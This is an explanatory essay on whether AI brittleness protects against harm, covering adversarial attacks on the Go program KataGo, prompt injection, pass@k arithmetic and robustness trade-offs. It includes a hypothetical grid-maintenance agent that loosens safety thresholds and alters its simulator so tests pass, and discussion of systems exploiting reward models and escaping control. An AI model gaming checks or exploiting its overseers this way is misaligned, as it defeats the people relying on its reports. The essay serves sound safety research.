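# Does the brittleness of AI systems make them safer, or only less useful?

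## What brittleness is, and why it can look like a protection

Brittleness is the tendency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that usually works to fail at random, under small or unusual changes, or under deliberate attack. A language model may solve a problem on one run and get it wrong on the next. An image classifier may mislabel an object because the light behind it has changed. An agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line, may obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page. The engineers who build such systems treat these failures as defects. People who worry about what AI systems could do on purpose, or in the hands of criminals, sometimes take comfort in them. Their reasoning runs as follows:

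1. A system that often fails cannot carry out a long harmful plan.
2. The same failures keep it from valuable work.
3. So whatever makes the system useful also makes it dangerous.

The conclusion also depends on a usually unstated assumption that the same failures prevent both harm and useful work, so that both become possible at the same time. If harm required less reliability than work does, a system could be too unreliable to employ but still reliable enough to hurt someone.

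Premise 1 is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give it some support in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts. They judge that AI systems would probably need to operate alone for long periods before they could permanently escape human control, and that the agents of February 2026 could not operate alone for that long. Those agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. But they also report that agents' time horizon (the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human) had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Premise 1 may therefore have been true of those agents but not of their successors.

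Bengio and colleagues write that even leading agents were unreliable enough to pose risks and to hamper deployment in many settings. This supports premise 2, that brittleness makes AI systems less useful. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that brittleness makes them safer, because Bengio and colleagues count unreliability as a source of harm.

### The "safe but useless" dilemma

The suspicion that safety and usefulness conflict has an older and more general form. *Safe but useless*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, presents it as critics' accusation that a proposed safety measure, if enforced strictly enough to make an AI safe, would also prevent the AI from doing anything worthwhile. The article uses safety scissors as an example. Blades just sharp enough to cut paper can still injure someone who works at it. Wrapping them in foam rubber prevents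 injuries but also stops them from cutting paper.

The AI counterpart in the article is a superintelligent system that is allowed to output only a single yes-or-no bit, which reports whether a theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. A separate program checks the proof, so people could trust a "yes", although the system might withhold one. But nobody knows how to do enough good with certified theorems. Arbital puts a rock at the far end of the scale, as the safest and least useful agent possible.

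Unlike foam rubber, which someone chose as a protection and which works every time, brittleness is unplanned and unreliable. A brittle system is more like a pair of sharp scissors that jams unpredictably. The jamming makes the scissors a poor tool but doesn't protect anyone from being cut between jams.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises the reassuring idea that an incapable agent does little harm. In its model, a designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy for them. The paper compares two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. It behaves like an untrained neural network controlling a robot, which falls over and lies there, leaving the world roughly as good as it was. The second knows the world thoroughly but not the designer's wishes, and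 optimises an arbitrary objective. It rearranges everything in pursuit of that objective, and the result is probably terrible. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the levels these two agents reach.

The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences. The bound is D × 1/a, where D grows with the number of bits needed to specify an acceptable outcome, and a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If no single outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the designer must supply at least a million times D. With less information, a sufficiently capable agent falls below the threshold. Random or simple behaviour does not, so in this model the danger comes from the agent's competence.

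Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent that acts at random will struggle even to get a code change accepted. But a very capable agent whose objective rewards few outages and passed simulation tests can loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. Outages fall until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout.

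The same paper replies to the claim that "safe means useless". It proves a result called Goldilocks' Law: under a mild condition, even a little information about the designer's wishes is enough for there to be some proxy and some level of restraint at which the agent does better than the ignorant baseline. There is therefore a useful middle between an agent that does nothing and one that causes a catastrophe, but the proof gives no method for finding it.

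This supports the view that brittleness is a protection less than it first seems to. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others (a second version relaxes this within groups of similar outcomes). More importantly, the harmless agent in the model is incompetent throughout, whereas a brittle system is competent most of the time. The grid example also depends on people reviewing code changes. An agent with direct control of the switches could do damage by acting at random.

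### Capability, robustness and reliability

The argument conflates several properties that a system can have separately. Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and researchers usually measure it by success rates on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Adversarial robustness is how well it holds up when someone searches for inputs that cause failure. Reliability covers how consistently and predictably a system performs in ordinary use, and how bad its failures are.

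*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of reliability on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, which here means only that failures do limited damage. It holds that none of these follows from capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be dependable within its limits.

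Their measure of consistency shows the difference between inability and occasional failure, which taking comfort in brittleness tends to hide. They score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every time at building a weapon is perfectly consistent, and its inability is a real protection. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. The word "brittle" describes this second agent, which can do the task but sometimes fails.

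Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under attack. Under that definition every robust system is safe, which already settles whether robustness brings safety. In the sense used above, a robust system only keeps performing, and what it does may be harmful.

### Three kinds of brittleness and three routes to harm

Random failure comes and goes while the task and the conditions stay the same. Agents built on language models are prone to it because the models choose their words partly by chance. Failure in unusual conditions is caused by something in the agent's surroundings. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that breaks when a database returns its columns in a different order. Failure under attack is caused deliberately. In a prompt injection, for instance, an outsider places text where an agent will read it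 in order to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to failure under attack, because the attacker picks the inputs.

Harm can happen by accident, when a system fails at a legitimate task; through misuse, when people direct a system to do damage; or because the system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intended. For each kind of brittleness, the table marks which of these routes to harm it could plausibly protect against.

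| | Accident | Misuse by people | System pursuing a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random failure** | Absent: the failure is the harm | Weak if tries are cheap; plausible if a failed try exposes the culprit | Plausible for long plans that allow no second chance |
| **Failure in unusual conditions** | Absent: the failure is the harm | Plausible against unfamiliar targets; weak if the culprit can rehearse | Plausible if skill breaks down; absent if only the goal goes astray |
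| **Failure under attack** | Absent: outsiders can cause the accident | Mostly absent: attacks get past safeguards | Plausible if defenders can exploit the weakness; so can others |

Brittleness does not protect against accidents. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks drawn from earlier frameworks, lists "lack of capability or robustness" as a separate risk, particularly in critical applications. A system that misreads a medical scan can hurt the patient without planning to. Applying premise 2, one could reply that unreliable systems will stay out of hospitals, but that depends on buyers knowing how unreliable the system is and acting on the knowledge.

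Whether brittleness hinders or helps misuse depends on who suffers from the failure. It slows down a criminal whose own agent writes faulty attack code, but helps one who attacks somebody else's agent. It also helps people misuse a model if a cleverly worded prompt can get past the safeguards that developers trained into it against harmful requests.

Brittleness seems most protective when an AI system has a wrong goal, because a scheme to escape human control would presumably be long and leave little room for blunders. That protection depends on unusual conditions damaging the system's skills. In goal misgeneralization, the brittle part is the goal. The system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend.

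Failure under attack has mixed implications for safety. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a well-intentioned system that outsiders can exploit is not necessarily dangerous, especially if it can improve itself and repair the flaw. The paper also raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will never become robust to attack. They might then constantly exploit one another, settle into something like mutually assured destruction, or agree to modify themselves to leave each other alone.

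### One success in many tries, no failure in many tasks

Why the same failure rate can ruin a worker and barely slow an attacker is a matter of simple probability. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case it succeeds at least once. Researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@k:

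pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is p multiplied by itself k times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced this measure under the name pass^k:

pass^k = p^k

For a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 1 and pass^k falls towards 0. Yao and colleagues explain that pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can identify a good attempt, and that pass^k suits work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer.

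A worker who gets 90% of tasks right has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finishing ten tasks without an error. An attacker who succeeds in only 10% of tries has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten. The worker is nine times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but only about half as likely to get the result they need. To have a 95% chance of finishing all ten tasks without an error, the worker would have to be right about 99.5% of the time, while the attacker can reach 95% with no improvement in skill by making 29 tries.

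Premise 1 amounts to a claim about pass^k. If any slip is fatal, a harmful plan of fifty steps, each with a 90% chance of going right, succeeds about 0.5% of the time. That is a serious obstacle and the best case for taking comfort in brittleness. But if the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance as before, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 60% of the time. The protection therefore depends both on how often the agent makes errors and on whether it can recover from them. An employer would also want the agent to recover from its errors, so usefulness and danger are closely linked here.

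### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the departures cut both ways.

An average success rate can hide large differences in difficulty between tasks. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, its average is 50%, and both pass@10 and pass^10 are also 50%. Applying the formulas to the average, as if every task were equally hard, would give 99.9% and 0.1%. Real agents fall between these two cases. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a model that passed 69% of single runs had a pass^8 of 44%, while the formula applied to the average gives 5%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker only on tasks that the agent has some chance of completing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that with unlimited attempts, pass@k becomes the share of such tasks.

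Shared faults have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues note that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together. If ten copies have exactly the same blind spot, ten tries are no more likely to succeed than one, and the attacker's chance of success falls from 65% back to 10%. A company that uses ten such copies gets more days without any error than the formula predicts, but when one copy is wrong, all ten are.

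*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that the usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k hold only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. Outside a laboratory, they often do. An attacker may learn from a failed attempt, which raises the odds of success on the next, but defenders may learn from it too. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and defenders notice half of all failed attempts and shut the attacker out as soon as they notice one. Each attempt then has a 45% chance of ending in exclusion and a 45% chance of leading to another attempt. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%, even with no limit on the number of attempts. Unreliability therefore protects far better when somebody is watching for failures. According to one philosophical argument, early failure is even a benefit, because it prompts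 repairs.

Testing has to be thorough, because a run of failures is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that zero observed successes do not establish a true success rate of zero. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail twenty independent tests in a row about 12% of the time. A tester who saw this might well conclude that the agent could not do the task, but an attacker with ten tries would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

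## Go programs that beat champions and lose to simple tricks

Testing can also make a system look more dependable than it is. In 2022 KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, though the second program lost to a human novice (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo rarely blunders in ordinary play, so its losses are an example of failure under attack without the other kinds of brittleness.

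### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its "liberties", and a player captures an enemy group by occupying all of them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At KataGo's own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

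V + α × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the network's average estimate over the positions already examined after that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined so far from the current one, n is how many of those come after this move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours plausible moves that are little-explored. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the move that looks worst for KataGo, with the same allowance for little-explored moves. Each trip through the tree is roughly one "visit", and KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

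KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that its network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than 128 search visits per move.

### Training an opponent that is good only at beating KataGo

The attackers could not see inside KataGo's network, but they could run it on any position. They trained a randomly initialised network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. KataGo, which trains by playing itself, uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies when it searches for a move. The attacking program queried KataGo's network instead. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

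Their first attacking program exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But the repair created a new weakness, and another attacking program learned to steer KataGo into positions where any move loses stones and passing is correct.

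When the team repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, they got a different and much stronger attack, which they call cyclic. Training it took just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move, which is well above human level.

KataGo lost less often with more search, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. (*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives 76% for ten million visits; with so few games, the difference could easily be chance.) Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

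More skilled versions of KataGo were not reliably less vulnerable either. The attack worked poorly against one very early, weak version. Based on an earlier stage of the attack's training, the team's Go expert suspected that this version survived because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to block the attack.

### The trap on the board

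The team's expert describes a typical game. The attacker plays badly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. Around move 20 the attacker begins to build a small square of stones that any competent player would consider lost. KataGo gradually surrounds it with a large ring of connected stones. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounds this ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that even someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the ring and the game. In such games its network typically estimates a better than 99% chance of winning most of the way through, often until one move before the capture.

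KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to its starting point undetected, so the network would count the same liberties several times and judge the ring to be very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play did little to correct this error.

People can use the trick without a computer's help. The expert learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, and a human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

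### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the trap was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would hold. They expected Go to be an easy case. The programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a game with one winner, resisting opponents is the whole task. They examined three defences:

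- **Training on trap positions.** They attacked KataGo's own networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on more hand-picked examples.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo.
- **A different network design.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. To test whether this caused the weakness, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

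The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program. Dashes mark combinations for which they give no exact figure.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
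| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine-round arms race | Cyclic, final round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks are all variants of the ring that differ in shape and size. A human would find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what the networks learned from one did not carry over to the next.

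The defences helped somewhat. The program from the arms race beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game once it used a little search, and at 4,096 visits it almost never lost to the separately trained attacker. The attack on the vision transformer took more than four times the compute that had gone into the transformer itself. But the arms-race program also became weaker at ordinary Go, much as image classifiers lose accuracy when engineers harden them. At 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of its games to the unhardened network it started from.

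Since the new design didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent with the same blind spots. If they are right, the result may not apply directly to systems that learn in other ways. They also mention another team's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust but still vulnerable.

The win rates in these experiments do not apply to any network later than May 2024, and a later version of KataGo may have fixed the weakness. The experiments still show that playing far above human level did not make these programs robust, and that success against old attacks was a poor guide to success against new ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) supports the second point outside Go. It tested 432 versions of an attack against each of six defences, and the versions that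 worked best against one defence were mostly not those that worked best against another. A defence therefore needs to be tested against attacks tuned to it.

Finding attacks with less compute might help defenders. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't train an opponent but searches directly for situations in which game-playing agents fail.

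People kept using KataGo despite the weakness, because someone who wants a position analysed is not trying to trap the program. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) still relies on it for this. KataGo stayed useful for years with a flaw that would have made it lose to a determined opponent, which counts against the idea that the same failures prevent both harm and useful work.

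### Would a weak spot let people stop a dangerous system?

KataGo plays Go far better than humans do, yet it has a flaw that a person can exploit. This might seem hopeful to people who worry about powerful AI. Perhaps every powerful system has such a flaw, which people could use to stop a system that threatened them.

Wang and colleagues give some reason to expect such flaws: perfect play in Go is too complex to compute, so KataGo must have weak spots, and most real tasks are messier than Go. But flaws aren't inevitable in every task. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no opponent can exploit it. A flaw also has to be found before it can help anyone, which is the harder problem.

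KataGo had been public since 2019 and was used by many enthusiasts and professionals, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before they did. Their systematic search took about 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor to find the passing trick, and over 2,200 such days and about a million games to find the cyclic attack. KataGo did not change during the search, and the attackers could lose games without penalty.

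People facing a dangerous system might have none of these advantages. They might be unable to practise against it, its operators might change it during the search, and a failed attempt might reveal their plan. They would do better to search for weaknesses in advance on a copy, which a developer can do with its own model. Practising on a related system might also help. Without further training, the cyclic attacker beat two other Go programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. The human expert often beat Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error.

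Even a flaw found in time may not help people stop a dangerous system. When the trap works in Go, KataGo loses and the game ends, but tricking a system that controls machinery or money might only make it do something different and equally harmful. A developer who found a flaw would also have to choose between repairing it and keeping it secret as a way to stop the system. Anyone else who discovered the flaw could use it too, including people who wanted to exploit the system for their own purposes. A flaw is therefore a poor substitute for an off switch, which is designed to stop the system and which its owners can keep others from using.

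### When the exploitable system is the one doing the checking

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* comes from FAR.AI, a research institute where several of the Go researchers worked. It argues that most proposals for making advanced AI do what its developers intend rely on helper systems to train or check the main one. If the helpers are as vulnerable as KataGo, the main system may exploit them.

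A common helper is a reward model. People rate examples of a system's output, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the main system then trains to get the highest predicted rating. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad output, training pushes the main system towards producing it. This resembles the attack on KataGo, with the reward model in KataGo's place. The training process searches for outputs that the reward model rates highly, so the main system doesn't need to be clever or intend to deceive. The essay notes that reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish.

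The danger depends on how developers use the helper. In the essay, the researchers rate it as high for reward models and for schemes in which AI helpers assist people in judging work too difficult for them to judge alone. They rate it as low to medium for training by imitation, where the main system learns to copy examples and gains little from fooling anyone. Tools that only inspect a system after training get the same rating, but the risk rises if developers keep adjusting and retraining the system until it passes. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, as are their probabilities for when robustness might be solved, which they define as the point when nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They compare that timing with the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society.

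| When robustness is solved | Probability | What the essay expects |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | The best case, although gradual progress could leave helpers exploitable for a while |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Helpers are still vulnerable when developers most need them |
| Never | 35% | Helpers stay vulnerable, and even well-intentioned systems remain targets |

In 2023 they gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive while its helper systems were still exploitable. For the middle case, they offer cryptography as a precedent. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but the standard that the United States adopted in 2001 has so far remained unbroken. For the last case, they point out that intelligence has not made people immune to manipulation, as the victims of cults show.

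The essay also accepts two reasons for taking comfort in brittleness: a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through mere incompetence, and easily fooled systems are a sign that transformative AI may be further off. But a well-intentioned system that outsiders can exploit might fail to hold a hostile one in check, or might allow a hostile one to develop in the first place. In both cases the danger comes from the hostile system, so the brittleness of the well-intentioned one offers no protection.

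One reply is that a reward model only has to judge correctly what the main system is currently producing, not withstand every possible attack, and people can keep correcting it. On this view, poor robustness means developers need more human ratings, but it doesn't make the method fail. The essay accepts that regular correction helps, but warns that the main system might find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well.

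The Go experiments provide some evidence for both sides. Training KataGo to resist a known attack took fewer resources than finding the attack, which favours correction as long as people notice each exploit. But its networks needed more training for almost every variant of the same trick. The essay suggests resetting the main system to an earlier state after each correction and training it again, so that the helper only has to avoid falling for the same exploit twice. The hardened Go programs came close to doing that, but the retrained system could still find a new variant, as the new attackers in Go did.

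## Image classifiers and language models: does robustness cost capability?

The hardened Go program resisted old attacks but lost about two-thirds of its games against the version it started from. If making a system robust always reduced its skill this much, developers would have to choose between a capable system and one that is hard to fool. Researchers have studied this trade-off most closely in image classifiers, where they can measure both robustness and capability. More recently, they have also studied it in language models.

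### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "dog" or "truck". An attacker can often make it confidently wrong by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, engineers search for the small change that most worsens the classifier's answer, then train the classifier on the altered picture.

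In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on ordinary pictures. It sometimes helped when they had few training pictures, because the altered pictures served as extra data. With full training sets it lowered accuracy, and training against stronger attacks lowered it further. To explain the loss, they constructed a task in which any robust classifier must lose accuracy.

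Each example in the task belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one dependable feature, which matches the class with probability p, and n weak features. Each weak feature is a small number η times the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature predicts the class barely better than chance, but averaging many of them cancels out the noise, and the average gives the right class more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√n. With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03.

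The attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 in this example. This is far too little to flip the sign of the dependable feature, which is always +1 or −1. But it moves the average of the weak features from η on the correct side of zero to η on the wrong side. A classifier that relies only on the weak features drops from over 99% accuracy to under 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. Call a classifier's robust accuracy the share of examples it gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. If it gets at least 1 − δ of ordinary examples right, then

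robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

The limit arises because attacked examples look like rare ordinary ones. After an attack, a typical example has a correct dependable feature and weak features that point to the wrong class. An unattacked example of the other class looks the same if its dependable feature happens to be wrong. Such examples make up 5% of ordinary data, and the classifier gets them right only by following the weak features. To be 99% accurate overall, it can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can follow the dependable feature at most a fifth of the time when the features conflict. Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95% of examples whose dependable feature is correct, or 19% of all examples.

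The limit rises quickly as ordinary accuracy falls. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%. At 95%, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier reaches it by ignoring the weak features altogether. In this task, a drop of four percentage points in ordinary accuracy therefore separates a classifier that an attacker can usually fool from one that an attacker can't affect.

The most accurate classifier here is brittle because it uses all the available information, including information an attacker can easily fake. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar pattern in 18 real classifiers, where smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. Its explanation is that telling one breed of dog from another requires sensitivity to fine details, which an attacker can alter without anyone noticing. If this held everywhere, more capable systems would be more brittle under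 attack.

### Do real pictures force the same choice?

Tsipras and colleagues' proof depends on the classes overlapping, so that an example of one can look exactly like an example of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real pictures overlap in this way by measuring how far apart the closest pictures from different categories were. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, even the closest such pair of training pictures differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers in standard tests may change each value by only 0.031. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found gaps of more than twice the permitted change in all four collections they examined, after setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

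Yang and colleagues then prove that, with such gaps, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. One such classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each category and picks the closest category. If members of different categories are always at least 2r apart, an attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it closer to its own category than to any other. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task.

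The classifier in the proof, however, needs to know every picture that could belong to each category, while a real one has to learn from a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier may not be learnable even if one exists and ordinary training works well. Under the title "No Free Robustness", it describes a family of tasks where both conditions hold.

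In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, much of the resistance to attack that a network gained from adversarial training did not carry over to new pictures. The network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training pictures, but was right on only 43.5% of new pictures under attack. Without an attack, it was right on 83.5% of new pictures. An ordinary network was right on 93.8% of new pictures without an attack and on none under attack.

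Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. On photographs of house numbers, one robust method with dropout reached 55% accuracy under attack and 95.2% on unaltered images, close to an ordinary network's 96.7%. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller. Better training therefore reduces the accuracy lost to robustness, at least on some tasks, but it did not eliminate the loss in these experiments.

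RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with a standard set of attacks, shows how far the field has come since then.

| Classifier | Pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Ranked first in late 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Ranked first in April 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
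| Ranked first in April 2026 | CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million additional synthetic pictures (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that people misjudge many of the altered pictures that fool the model, so part of the remaining gap may come from pictures that the attack has made unclear to anyone.

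The table's gap of 1.1 percentage points understates the loss in ordinary accuracy from robustness, because the ordinary model in the first row uses a much smaller network than the robust model. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which makes the gap closer to six points. *VanillaBench* (2026) addresses this problem by pairing each robust model on the leaderboard with the accuracy that the same network design reaches under ordinary training.

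Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If every mistake does equal harm, the robust model in the table causes less harm than the ordinary one when attackers have altered more than about 1.5% of the pictures it sees. Compared with an ordinary model that has perfect accuracy on unaltered pictures, the threshold is about 8%. Attackers would presumably choose mistakes that do more harm than average, which would lower both thresholds.

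### Do larger language models resist attack better?

A change too small to notice is harder to define for text than for images, so researchers usually let the attacker add text and count how often the language model's answer changes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used this method on models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the tasks required a choice between two answers, such as whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive. The team, which included two of the Go researchers, counted only cases that a model had got right before the attack, so that they did not mistake lack of skill for lack of robustness.

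Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another, even though it had more than fifty times as many parameters. When the task was to judge which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

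Larger models did resist attacks better in a test where they had to refuse harmful requests. These models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it.

Adversarial training improved robustness much more than increasing model size did. After five rounds of training, the attacks' success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. This is the clearest evidence that models can become more robust without losing capability, though it comes from narrow tasks on which even small models did well. The experiments did not test whether the training harmed a model's other abilities, such as writing or programming.

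Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one, but the protection had limits. When the team moved the attacker's text slightly from its usual position, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When the team moved it much further, no model reliably resisted. As in Go, defenders who prepared well for a known attack could still fail against a variation on it.

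Howe and colleagues also compared the computation attackers used with the computation defenders used for adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. But larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacks would eventually require more computation than defence. In these experiments, the attacker also had to run a new computation for every message, while the defender only had to train the model once.

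*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a preregistered study, in which researchers fix their analysis before they see the results. It measures how much computation a defender needs to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% and keep it there at the next check. The defence counts only if accuracy on ordinary text stays within two percentage points of where it started. Larger models needed less computation relative to their original training. Across variants of the analysis, the computation needed for defence grew with model size with an exponent between 0.45 and 0.61, where 1 would mean that it grew in proportion. With an exponent of 0.5, a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as much computation.

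This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more total computation to reach the same robustness, since the total can rise while the share falls. But the favourable exponent applies only when the defender trains against a strong attack. After training against a weaker one, models of every size missed the 10% target, with the strong attack still succeeding at least 15% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't count on the favourable exponent.

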